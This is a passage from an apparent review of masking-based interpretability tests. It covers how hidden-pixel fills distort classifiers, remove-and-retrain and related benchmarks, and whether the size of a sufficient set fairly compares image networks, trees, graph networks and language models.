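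Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies of the network trained on photographs masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The visible pixels still held most of the information, but the original network could not use it. With I = 0.90 for both, the index F·I is 0.006 for the original network and 0.75 for the new copies.

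### Five fills on one strip of pixels

Take an invented picture of seven pixels in a row, showing a dark pole against a bright sky. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 100:

90, 90, 90, 30, 90, 90, 90

A simple classifier outputs "pole" if any two neighbouring pixels differ by more than 35. A mask hides the middle three pixels, including the pole. Blurring replaces each hidden pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Inpainting continues the visible sky across the gap, and random draws fill it with values from other pictures.

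| Fill | Middle three pixels | Largest difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 90 | pole |
| Average brightness | 50, 50, 50 | 40 | pole |
| Blur | 70, 70, 70 | 20 | no pole |
| Inpainting | 90, 90, 90 | 0 | no pole |
| Random draws | 75, 20, 60 | 55 | pole |

With zeros, averages or these random draws, the classifier still answers "pole" although the pole is gone. The four sky pixels would therefore count as sufficient, with a fraction hidden of 3/7. The same fills cause the opposite error on a picture of plain sky. Masking makes it identical to the masked picture of the pole, so the classifier's answer changes to "pole", and the three hidden pixels seem vital although they were unimportant.

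Blur and inpainting avoid both errors here, but they can restore some of what the mask hid. The blurred pole leaves a dip of 20 that plain sky would not, so a classifier with a threshold of 15 would still detect the pole. A generative model might paint in a new pole, as the generator in Bharti and colleagues' test added new smiles.

Tests on real networks show similar trade-offs. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that filling hidden regions with black, average or random colours distorted a convolutional network's answers in much the same way. Blurring distorted them less, but the researchers could still roughly tell what was in fully blurred photographs. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden regions and found that filling each region with its own average colour hid less from the network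 than using one solid colour for all of them, especially when the regions were small.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean and blur fills. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one fill but does not remove the error. On the strip above, two of the three fills give the wrong answer.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed them step by step. When they blacked out half the patches at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph.

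They compared this network with a vision transformer, which turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could drop the hidden patches instead of painting over them. The transformer kept its original answers for much longer as they removed more patches, and when an answer did change, the new one was usually related to the old. For one photograph of a flatworm, its answers were "flatworm" and "sea slug", while ResNet-50's included "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". However, dropping tokens can hide only whole patches, and the remaining tokens keep their positions, so the transformer could in principle respond to the shape of the gap.

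The shift also affected tests of explanations. Jain and colleagues hid the regions that LIME ranked highest and counted how often ResNet-50's answer changed. Hiding random regions changed it about as often, so the test could not distinguish LIME's explanations from random ones. Masks from Fong and Vedaldi's method did no better. On the transformer, LIME's explanations clearly beat random ones. They also beat random ones on ResNet-50 after it was trained with half the patches blacked out. Similar training made little difference to the transformer.

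### The shape of the hole

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted a convolutional network to skip hidden regions as a transformer can. Such a network computes each layer's values from small windows of the layer before. Their method, layer masking, changes the calculation at every layer:

1. The program fills the hidden cells nearest the visible part with the average of their neighbours, so that the edge of the mask doesn't create a sharp jump.
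2. The layer performs its usual calculation.
3. The program keeps every result whose window contained at least one visible cell, and sets the others to zero.

ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with up to half the patches removed at random. Averaged over all levels of removal, its accuracy was 0.58 with layer masking, 0.24 with grey patches and 0.18 with black ones. Black patches did more damage when placed at random than when they covered the most important parts of the picture first, which gave an average of 0.34. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered black squares looking like a maze. With layer masking, removing the most important parts first did more damage, as expected, with an average of 0.48 compared with 0.58 for random removal.

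They also tested whether a mask's outline reveals the hidden object. A hole shaped like sunglasses suggests sunglasses, even if every pixel of them is gone. They hid objects exactly along their outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and moved the quarters to opposite corners, which kept the area the same but destroyed the outline. Of the three methods, layer masking had the lowest accuracy with intact outlines and the highest with broken ones, which suggests that the network relied least on the mask's shape under this method. The fill colour also affected the network's predictions. With black fill, it often labelled a prairie grouse a black grouse.

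A common remedy is to train the classifier on masked pictures from the start. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) recommends this and reports that it makes a network more robust to masking. Balasubramanian and Feizi agree that it helps, but call it a partial solution. A ResNet-50 trained with grey patches handled large grey areas well, but it still seemed to use the mask's shape to predict classes such as sunglasses. Layer masking needs no training, but it requires access to the network's inner layers, and it still fills a small area at the edge of the mask with averages.

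### Retraining after every mask

Hooker and colleagues turned their comparison into a test of attribution maps called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They use the method being evaluated to rank the pixels of every training and test picture, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and train a new network on the result. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" showed why retraining is needed, using artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. It tested the worst possible ranking, which puts those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the uninformative features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone. On photographs, three common methods, including Integrated Gradients,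 did no better than random rankings under ROAR, the paper's remove-and-retrain test. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of an image did far better.

ROAR requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues made 540 masked versions of three image collections and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) left out ImageNet because ROAR would have needed too many training runs.

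ROAR also tests a retrained network, not the one that a researcher wants to explain. Suppose that either half of a digit is enough to identify it and the original network uses only the top half. A network retrained without the top half will learn to use the bottom and remain accurate, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the top half did not matter to the original network.

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which is closer to a test of sufficiency: they kept the top-ranked pixels and retrained. This barely separated the methods, probably because a classifier retrained on a random tenth of the pixels already reaches 63.53% accuracy, which leaves little room for a better ranking to improve on it.

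### A fill that is harder to detect

Retraining creates another problem because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured how much those positions reveal by training a network on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that received full pictures. This is label leakage, as in the previous section, but here the attribution method was not trained together with a predictor.

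In their example, the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right side of a picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR removes it. But the hole is on the same side as the object was, so the retrained network still gets the answer right, and ROAR gives the good map a low score.

They describe the problem with an equation in terms of mutual information:

information in the filled picture = information in the values + information in the mask − correction

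Each term measures information about the class, and the correction is the information that the mask would add to the filled picture. When the fill is one fixed colour, the mask is easy to work out from the picture, so the correction is close to zero and the mask's information about the class counts in full. The remedy is therefore a fill that makes the mask hard to detect.

The ROAD method replaces each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If one direct neighbour has brightness 30 and the other seven neighbours have 60, the fill is 55. Where neighbouring pixels are hidden too, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise exact averages.

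Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with a fixed colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the new fill. The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining and takes 33 seconds per method, while ROAR takes 3,903.

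Two tests can agree and both be wrong. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD share a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. The fill also makes the fraction of pixels hidden harder to interpret. Direct neighbours in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so an average of neighbours is often close to the real pixel. A scattered mask could therefore hide many pixels but little of the picture, as with Vandenhirtz and Vogt's grid.

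### Fine-tuning on random masks

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, keep some retraining but make it independent of the explanations. They fine-tune one copy of the classifier (train it a little further) on inputs with random parts hidden. These masks are unrelated to any explanation, so their pattern cannot reveal the class. During the test, they remove a random portion of the features being tested, never more than the largest share they hid in fine-tuning. The same copy works for every explanation method, so the procedure takes much less computation than ROAR.

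To check the test itself, they took a good attribution map and added more and more noise, which gave them a series of maps whose correct order they knew. The table shows results for Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100. A value of 1 means the test found the correct order, and −1 means it found the reverse. (The paper uses the opposite sign for removal.)

| Test | Removing top-ranked pixels | Keeping top-ranked pixels |
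|---|---|---|
| Masking with no remedy | −0.81 | 1.00 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the maps almost exactly backwards when it removed the top-ranked pixels. Keeping those pixels instead is closer to a test of sufficiency, and that version worked without any remedy. This is reassuring for ranking explanations, but less so for measuring how much of the input can be hidden. If an unfamiliar fill lowered every accuracy by 30 points, the order would stay the same, but many visible parts that were sufficient would fail the test.

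The results varied with the kind of data. On sensor readings used to detect faults in boilers, the correlation for keeping the top-ranked features was 0.22 with plain masking, 0.36 with ROAR and 0.86 with F-Fidelity. On two text collections, plain masking already produced near-perfect rankings, and Zheng and colleagues recommend using it there.

F-Fidelity never hides more of an input during testing than was hidden during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning hid at most half of each input, F-Fidelity could not be used to directly check a claim that 98% of a picture can be hidden.

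### Text models that accept masks

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to the usual account of the problem. They argue that when a particular trained model's confidence falls, the cause is clearly the change in the words. The problem, in their view, is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. A model trained without placeholders has learned nothing about them, so its response to one may depend on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from.

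In a comparison of five ways of removing words, accuracy held up best with the standard placeholder or when the model's attention was kept from reaching the hidden words. Setting the internal numbers for those words to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than the best method. Averaging the model's answers over substitute words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse, even though the substitutes are real words, possibly because the substitutes add evidence of their own.

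Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every text to the training data. This raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the best explanations from a random search had a sufficiency score of −1.54 points with ordinary models and 15.38 with the retrained ones. The scores changed much less on the other collections. Lower scores are better, so the ordinary models seemed easier to explain on SNLI. Hase and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar fragments, which more easily push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. A search for the smallest sufficient set could exploit the same reactions and overstate how much of the input can be hidden. The error on Hooker and colleagues' photographs was in the opposite direction.

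Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this training to any amount of masking. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned to fill in masked words, on 16 datasets. They left half of each training batch complete and hid a random share of each text in the other half, from 0% to 100%. On average, accuracy on complete texts did not fall. With every word hidden, ordinary models did worse than always choosing the most common class, while the models trained with masking matched that baseline.

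Madsen and colleagues also checked whether masked texts were still unlike the model's training data, by comparing the model's internal values for them with those for randomly masked texts. Only the new models passed consistently, except on a few datasets when every word was hidden. For one dataset, BoolQ, they suspect that the ordinary model retained some of its earlier training on the placeholder. Earlier remedies had no such check, though passing it does not prove that the masked texts resemble the training data.

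The main advantage is that the tested model can be the one people use. However, the developer has to plan for this, and training takes about twice as many passes through the data. On some artificial reasoning tasks, training the larger model was unstable and failed in up to three of five runs. The method also depends on RoBERTa's earlier training with masks, so it can't be applied directly to models that generate text word by word.

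### Whether image networks cope with masks

Researchers still disagree about how far masked-input shift undermines tests on ordinary image networks. The main evidence for trusting these tests comes from vision transformers. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite earlier work in which transformers reached up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of each image blacked out at random. In Jain and colleagues' tests, masking distorted a transformer far less than ResNet-50, even when patches were blacked out instead of dropped as tokens. In 2026, Trędowicz and colleagues reported results suggesting that their masks did not succeed solely because they were fitted to the network used to evaluate them. Those results address a slightly different concern, since two networks with similar training could react to the same fill in the same way.

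However, missing evidence does not easily explain the fall to 0.5% that Hooker and colleagues found, and Zheng and colleagues showed in 2025 that the shift can reverse a ranking. Sridhar and colleagues warned in 2026 that masked inputs can cause erratic predictions and inflated confidence. They proposed calibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities without retraining the whole model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, argues that tests on vision transformers should block attention to the hidden patches instead of filling them with a fixed value or noise, and notes that this is not yet common in medical imaging.

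Much of this disagreement comes from testing different networks with different fills. The evidence against plain masking is strongest for convolutional networks that never trained on masks, and masking is easiest to defend for transformers with dropped patches. Even for those transformers, high accuracy on masked pictures doesn't prove that masking is a fair test, because the outline of the hole can also help a network classify correctly. Zheng and colleagues suggest measuring a model's accuracy under random masks of different sizes before choosing a test. For a fraction-hidden score, the relevant accuracy is the one at the same fraction. If it is close to zero, as it was for ResNet-50 with 90% of the pixels hidden, a failed test is a poor guide to whether the visible part contained enough evidence.

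## Comparing scores across model types

Suppose one image network gives the same answers with 95% of each photograph hidden, while another can do so with at most 76% hidden. Tagaris and Stafylopatis's formula gives the first network a higher interpretability score. But the gap may come from the networks' training, the value used to fill the hidden pixels, or the search for which pixels to hide, and a researcher has to rule these out before concluding anything about interpretability.

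### Fifteen image networks

Kelly and colleagues found gaps of this size in a comparison of fifteen networks, three from each of five families, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Inception and ResNet are older convolutional designs, and ConvNeXt is a newer one that borrows ideas from transformers. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and EVA is a version of it that can grow to about a billion adjustable numbers. For each network and photograph, they used ReX to find a small set of pixels that preserves the top class, with zeros in the hidden places. The table gives the range within each family on the 500 photographs with known labels:

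| Family | Share visible | Fraction hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 0.75–0.77 | 80.0–84.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 0.86–0.87 | 82.8–84.2% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 0.84–0.90 | 87.2–90.0% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 0.93–0.95 | 89.0–89.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.0–8.1% | 0.92–0.95 | 88.0–89.4% |

ReX accepts a set only if the network's classification stays the same, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy on the masked photographs is therefore the same as on the full ones, fidelity is exactly 1, and the index F·I equals the fraction of the image hidden. EVA Giant, the billion-parameter model, would score 0.95 and Inception V3 0.76.

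Kelly and colleagues compared the families with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses ranks instead of averages and so works on skewed data. The families differed clearly (p < 0.001). The Friedman test, which compares models on the same photographs, also found differences within every family except Inception. A smaller check on 50 photographs from another collection, Caltech-256, again found differences between families, but not between individual models within EVA, Inception or ResNet. The gap between families is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of photographs, but these tests cannot identify its cause.

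Kelly and colleagues also estimated that a wrong answer added 2.6 percentage points to the share of the picture a network needed to see, after allowing for differences between the models. Differences in error rates explain very little of the gap between families. Inception V3 was wrong on 20.0% of the photographs and EVA Giant on 10.6%, a difference that accounts for about 0.2 points of the 18.5-point gap.

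Kelly and colleagues call the large networks "myopic" and do not take the small sets as a sign of interpretability. They suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting, where a model has learned details of its training data that do not hold in general, and raise concerns about using such models in healthcare. The evidence for overfitting here is weak, because an overfitted network should do badly on new photographs, and EVA Giant was more accurate on them than Inception V3. Kelly and colleagues also raise the possibility that small sets could mean a network handles zeros well. They add that larger networks tend to have smaller sets, but ViT is an exception. ViT Large left 9.9% of the picture visible, and the two versions of ViT Huge left 10.3% and 15.6%.

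The sets also differ in position. Kelly and colleagues measured their overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two set sizes. It averaged 0.29 for EVA Giant and ConvNeXt but 0.14 for EVA Giant and Inception. Part of that difference is due to set size. If one set covers 5% of a picture and the other 22%, the coefficient cannot exceed 2·5/(5 + 22) = 0.37, even when the smaller set lies inside the larger one. Relative to that limit, EVA and Inception overlap about as much as EVA and ConvNeXt, whose sets are similar in size.

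### Patches that work together

A different procedure gave a different order. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran Shitole and colleagues' beam search on 13 networks and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept its 49 patches and its threshold of 90% of the full picture's class probability, and blurred the hidden patches. They then removed patches from each sufficient set and counted the smaller sets that still reached 50%. Here are six of the networks:

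| Network | Patches per set | Fraction hidden | Smaller sets that reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.28 | 0.85 | 297 |
| ResNet50, newer training | 5.94 | 0.88 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.14 | 0.87 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.01 | 0.84 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 7.72 | 0.84 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 5.77 | 0.88 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if its confidence builds up from many patches, so that removing one lowers the confidence only a little. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are compositional. A disjunctive network reaches high confidence from a few patches and loses it quickly when one of them is removed, but it can often use another group of patches instead. The distilled DeiT-S, which learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, behaves more like a disjunctive network.

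In these results, ordinary transformers need slightly more of the picture than most convolutional networks. In Kelly and colleagues' results, EVA and most of the ViT models need less than ResNet and Inception. Part of the reason may be that the two groups tested different models, since most of Jiang and colleagues' networks have only about 25 million adjustable numbers. But the rule for sufficiency could reverse an order by itself. Take an invented picture of a dog and two networks, with the best patches revealed first:

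| Patches visible | Network A, probability of "dog" | Network B, probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 ("wolf" is higher) |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 (now the top class) |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| All 49 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

If the top class only has to stay the same, A needs one patch and B needs two. Under the 90% rule, A has to reach 0.855, which takes four patches, while B has to reach only 0.45, which takes three. So A, the more confident network, has a larger fraction of its input hidden than B under the first rule but a smaller fraction under the second.

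In the real data, changing the fill value reversed which model needed fewer patches. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the blur with plain grey, ResNet50's average set grew from 7.28 to 7.65 patches, while Swin-T's shrank from 8.01 to 6.99. They suggest that grey may also weaken the evidence for competing classes, so a transformer needs fewer patches to be confident.

Training affected scores as much as design did. The two ResNet50 networks in the table have the same design, but the newer training recipe reduced the average set size by 1.34 patches, more than the difference between ResNet50 and Swin-T. Repeating the same training can also change the average set size. When Jiang and colleagues trained DeiT-S three times from different random starting points, the average had a standard deviation of 0.74 patches, compared with 0.07 for Swin-T.

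Two networks can also have the same fraction hidden but respond differently when patches are removed. Most image networks rescale their internal numbers as they go, a step called normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each channel, or type of pattern that a layer detects, separately, while layer normalisation rescales the channels together. Jiang and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in a version of ConvNeXt-T with smaller filters. The average set shrank only from 6.56 patches to 6.50, so the fraction hidden stayed at 0.87. But the number of smaller sets that reached 50% fell from 3,090 to 673, which means the version with batch normalisation loses confidence much faster as patches are removed.

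### Tolerance of missing parts

A network that stays accurate when patches are blanked will tend to have small sufficient sets when the fill is blank. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) set a random half of the patches in ImageNet photographs to zero. ResNet50's accuracy fell to 0.1%, while DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, was still right 70% of the time. For the larger DeiT-B, a random tenth of the picture was enough to classify 37% of the photographs correctly, without any search for a better tenth.

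In another test, Naseer and colleagues kept the whole photograph visible but shrank it to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a 224 by 224 black canvas. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet50 5.4%. Shrinking removes some detail, but the black area probably caused much of ResNet50's difficulty. A search that replaces hidden pixels with black would have to keep extra pixels visible for such a network, even if the network needs little evidence.

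The transformers divide a picture into squares. They did better when the blanked-out regions lined up with those squares, and their advantage shrank considerably when the regions were very large. A search over patches can therefore favour a transformer if both use the same grid.

Naseer and colleagues attribute the transformers' tolerance to the use of attention, which lets a network draw on whichever patches are still informative. *OASIC* (2026) instead attributes it largely to self-supervised pre-training, in which a network first learns from unlabelled pictures. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the DeiT models learned from labelled photographs. But unlike ResNet50, the DeiT models also trained on heavily altered pictures, so comparing them with ResNet50 does not separate the effects of design from those of training.

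A classifier's tolerance of missing input seems to depend on both its training and its design. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) reports that convolutional networks lose accuracy more slowly under occlusion if they trained on pictures with erased rectangles. In *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022), Li, Wu and colleagues trained a transformer and a ResNet-50 in several ways on 100 ImageNet classes. Both networks tolerated missing patches better after training on pictures with missing or replaced patches, and better still after pre-training to reconstruct the hidden parts of pictures. The transformer still held up better than the ResNet-50 as more patches disappeared, which suggests that design matters too. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) also concludes that both training and design contribute.

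*Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (Lee, Bargal and colleagues, 2023) gives the most closely matched comparison of the two designs, using ConvNeXt and Swin networks of equal size and similar accuracy. When Lee and colleagues replaced patches in each test picture with patches from another picture, ConvNeXt lost much more accuracy than Swin. After training on pictures altered in this way, ConvNeXt matched the original Swin, and the smaller version's accuracy on normal photographs stayed at 82.1%. The same training barely changed Swin. ConvNeXt's improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of occlusion. On photographs with objects such as drones and skateboards pasted over them, the training raised the smaller ConvNeXt's accuracy from 47.6% to 48.9%, still well below Swin's 56.5%.

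Training on masked pictures may help explain the gaps that Kelly and colleagues found. The two families with the smallest sufficient sets, EVA and ConvNeXt V2, both began their training by predicting the hidden parts of masked pictures. They are also among the largest and most accurate models in the comparison, so masked training is only one possible explanation. To test it, researchers would need to train the same design with and without masked pictures and search for sufficient sets in both versions. Until someone does, the gap between 0.95 and 0.76 is weak evidence that EVA is more interpretable than Inception.

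### Decision trees

In a decision tree, the answers to a series of questions, such as "Is income above 40?", form a path to a class. The features are the columns of the table. Under the strict test of sufficiency, hiding a column means letting it take any value. People usually take the path itself as the explanation and consider trees interpretable because paths can be short.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that paths in decision trees often contain conditions the answer does not need. Suppose the reading classifier from earlier is a tree that tests whether the piece is short, then whether it starts a new thread, then whether the user knows the author. For a short follow-up by a known author, the path has three conditions, but "short" and "known author" are enough for the answer "read". The fraction hidden is 0 if we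 count every condition on the path, and 1/3 if we count only the smallest sufficient set.

The gap between a tree path and a sufficient set can be as large as we like. The earlier classifier answers yes if at least one of ten features is 1, and the smallest tree for this rule checks the features one by one. If only the last feature checked is 1, the path has ten conditions, although that feature alone guarantees a yes. The fraction of features hidden is 0 for the path and 0.9 for the sufficient set.

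Izza and colleagues found redundant conditions in trees from textbooks and several learning programs, and even in trees that are provably the smallest possible. They give fast methods for removing these conditions, and warn that leaving them in could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. The conclusion depends on that definition. A reader can follow every step of the ten-question tree, and its length does not make the rule obscure.

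A tree's score means little next to an image network's because their inputs differ so much in size. With five columns, any explanation that shows at least one column has a fraction hidden of 0.8 or less, while a picture with 50,000 pixels can reach 0.999. It is also harder to hide inputs under the strict test than with a single fill value. Even when comparing trees, a researcher has to decide whether to count conditions or columns, since a path may check income twice, first against 30 and later against 60.

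### Graph networks

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network updates the numbers at each node using those of its neighbours, usually over several layers, and then classifies a node or the whole graph. To hide features, researchers remove nodes, delete edges or set the values attached to a node to zero.

The usual scores for graph classifiers resemble those for text but have different names. "Fidelity+" corresponds to comprehensiveness and "Fidelity−" to the sufficiency score. Neither is the ratio of accuracies that Tagaris and Stafylopatis call fidelity. "Sparsity" is the fraction of the graph that is hidden, meaning the part outside the explanation.

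Suppose a network labels a molecule of 20 atoms and 21 bonds as toxic because of a group of three atoms joined by two bonds. Sparsity is 0.85 if we count atoms and 0.90 if we count bonds. The choice also affects what the network still receives. Deleting a bond leaves both atoms in place, so a network that counts nitrogen atoms would give the same answer with every bond deleted. Its sparsity by bonds would be 1, even though it needs the atoms.

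A network's depth can also affect its score. In a standard two-layer network that classifies one node at a time, information travels at most two edges. If a graph has 10,000 edges and only 50 lie within that range, the other 9,950 cannot affect the answer, so sparsity is at least 0.995 before any search begins. A deeper network could draw on more of the graph and might score lower for that reason alone. Counting only the edges within range removes this advantage, but then the two networks' scores have different denominators.

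### Language models

For a language model, the features are usually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes testing a token's importance by deleting it, masking it with a placeholder, or replacing it with another token. An explanation can also consist of pairs of tokens or longer spans. In a fact-checking task, for example, it may matter that the same name appears in both the claim and the evidence, which a list of single tokens does not show. If the claim has 10 tokens and the evidence has 30, there are 300 pairs with one token from each. An explanation with three of these pairs hides 99% of the pairs, but it may show six of the 40 tokens and so hide only 85% of them.

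Models also split text into tokens differently. One may treat "unwatchable" as a single token, and another may split it into "un", "watch" and "able". Suppose this word is enough to classify a ten-word review as negative, and every other word is one token. The fraction hidden is 9/10 for the first model and 9/12 for the second, although the visible text is identical. Counting words or characters avoids the problem.

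For text, the choice of what replaces the removed tokens matters at least as much as it does for pictures. When Bassan and colleagues trained their film-review model with random tokens in the gaps instead of a placeholder, the average sufficient set grew from 29% of the text to 50%. A placeholder also favours models that were trained with it. But Madsen and colleagues note that models trained to fill in masked text usually have only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked during training, while tests may mask all of them.

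In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) apply similar tests to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They treat the prompt, the reasoning and the answer as three blocks, and hide a block by leaving its text in place but stopping the answer from drawing on it directly. The reasoning is sufficient if a second model can predict the answer from it, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. They estimate necessity by measuring how much the answer's probabilities shift when the model cannot use the reasoning.

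Jia and colleagues tried the scores on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Qwen's reasoning mentioned the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen to score higher on necessity, but it scored lower. The sufficiency score and two gradient-based scores gave the expected order. With only two models, any score has an even chance of getting the order right by luck. A model could also mention the hint without needing its reasoning, by taking the answer straight from the prompt. Still, a clear difference between two models in a masking score can contradict other evidence about them.

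### Conditions for a fair comparison

A researcher comparing two models should choose models of similar accuracy and use the same inputs, unit, fill value, threshold and search for both. The inputs should also have the same resolution, because enlarging a picture can by itself raise the fraction hidden. Kelly and colleagues' networks took pictures of different sizes, but defining the mask on one coarse grid for both networks would largely remove this effect. The simplest way to compare a decision tree with a neural network is to give both the same columns of a table.

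The search method can affect the score more than the model family does. In Bassan and colleagues' ImageNet tests on one standard network, the sufficient input subsets method left 0.15% of the picture visible, Anchors left 20%, and a search based on Fong and Vedaldi's method left 79%. A comparison should also count only sets that pass the sufficiency test. Using the same program for both models helps, but it may still be worse at finding small sets for one of them. A quick check is to test each model's sets on the other model. If a small set from EVA also preserves Inception's prediction, Inception's own larger set was not the smallest available.

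The same sets can pass one test and fail another. On MNIST, nearly all the sets that Anchors found preserved the classifier's answer under Bassan and colleagues' attacks, but only 16.1% did so when zeros replaced the hidden pixels. A researcher should therefore fix the threshold and the values that replace hidden inputs before the search starts, then repeat the comparison with at least one other choice of each.

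Accuracy is harder to equalise, but a researcher can compare the models only on inputs that both classify correctly, as Kelly and colleagues did when they compared the positions of sets. Training several copies of each model would show how much of the difference in scores comes from chance, but this is rarely practical for a network with a billion parameters.

If only one of the models was trained on a particular fill, using that fill for both gives that model an advantage. Giving each model the fill it handles best, such as dropped patches for a transformer and a blur for a convolutional network, reduces this advantage but makes the tests different. A third option is to fine-tune both models on the same random masks, though the scores then describe the fine-tuned copies rather than the originals. If the models rank in the same order under all three approaches, the fill is unlikely to be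 the cause of the difference between their scores.

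## Whether a smaller visible part is easier for people to understand

Even a fair comparison establishes only that one model can keep its answers with less of its input than another. Calling that model more interpretable takes a further argument about people. Tagaris and Stafylopatis start from a definition that mentions them: a model is interpretable if it can produce explanations that humans understand. Their formula then counts hidden features, with no humans involved. The argument that connects the two goes roughly like this:

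1. The visible part is what the model used to reach its answer.
2. The fewer features are visible, the easier they are for a person to understand.
3. So a model that needs fewer features is more interpretable.

Researchers often assume that smaller explanations are easier to understand. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) calls this a widely held belief, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes a similar view as a common assumption.

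### Whether the model used the visible part

A sufficient set could have produced the classifier's answer, but the classifier may have relied on other features. The input may repeat the same evidence elsewhere, or the values that replaced the hidden part may have helped. The search program also affects which features appear. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the "sufficient input subsets" search to CIFAR-10 photographs. For one network, the visible pixels clustered along the bottom edge only because of how the program broke ties between pixels. A faster search found different sets that also passed the test, so passing it cannot show which pixels the network relied on when it had the whole picture.

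The claim is safer for Hide-and-Seek's seeker, which receives only the masked input, although label leakage is still possible.

### Pixels that people cannot recognise

Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in a part of the picture that means nothing to a person. To test for it, they kept the 5% of pixels that the search ranked highest, about 51 of 1,024, and set the rest to zero. A ResNet18 network was right 95.2% of the time on full pictures and 94.8% of the time on these reduced ones. With a random 5% of the pixels, the network did no better than guessing.

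Four people then tried to classify the remnants of 100 pictures that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% in an earlier test of people on full pictures. Carter and colleagues suspect that colour helped people do better than the 10% expected from guessing, since blue suggests a plane, a ship or a bird. The sample was small and the participants had no chance to practise, but neither fact is likely to explain the 75-point gap between remnants and full pictures.

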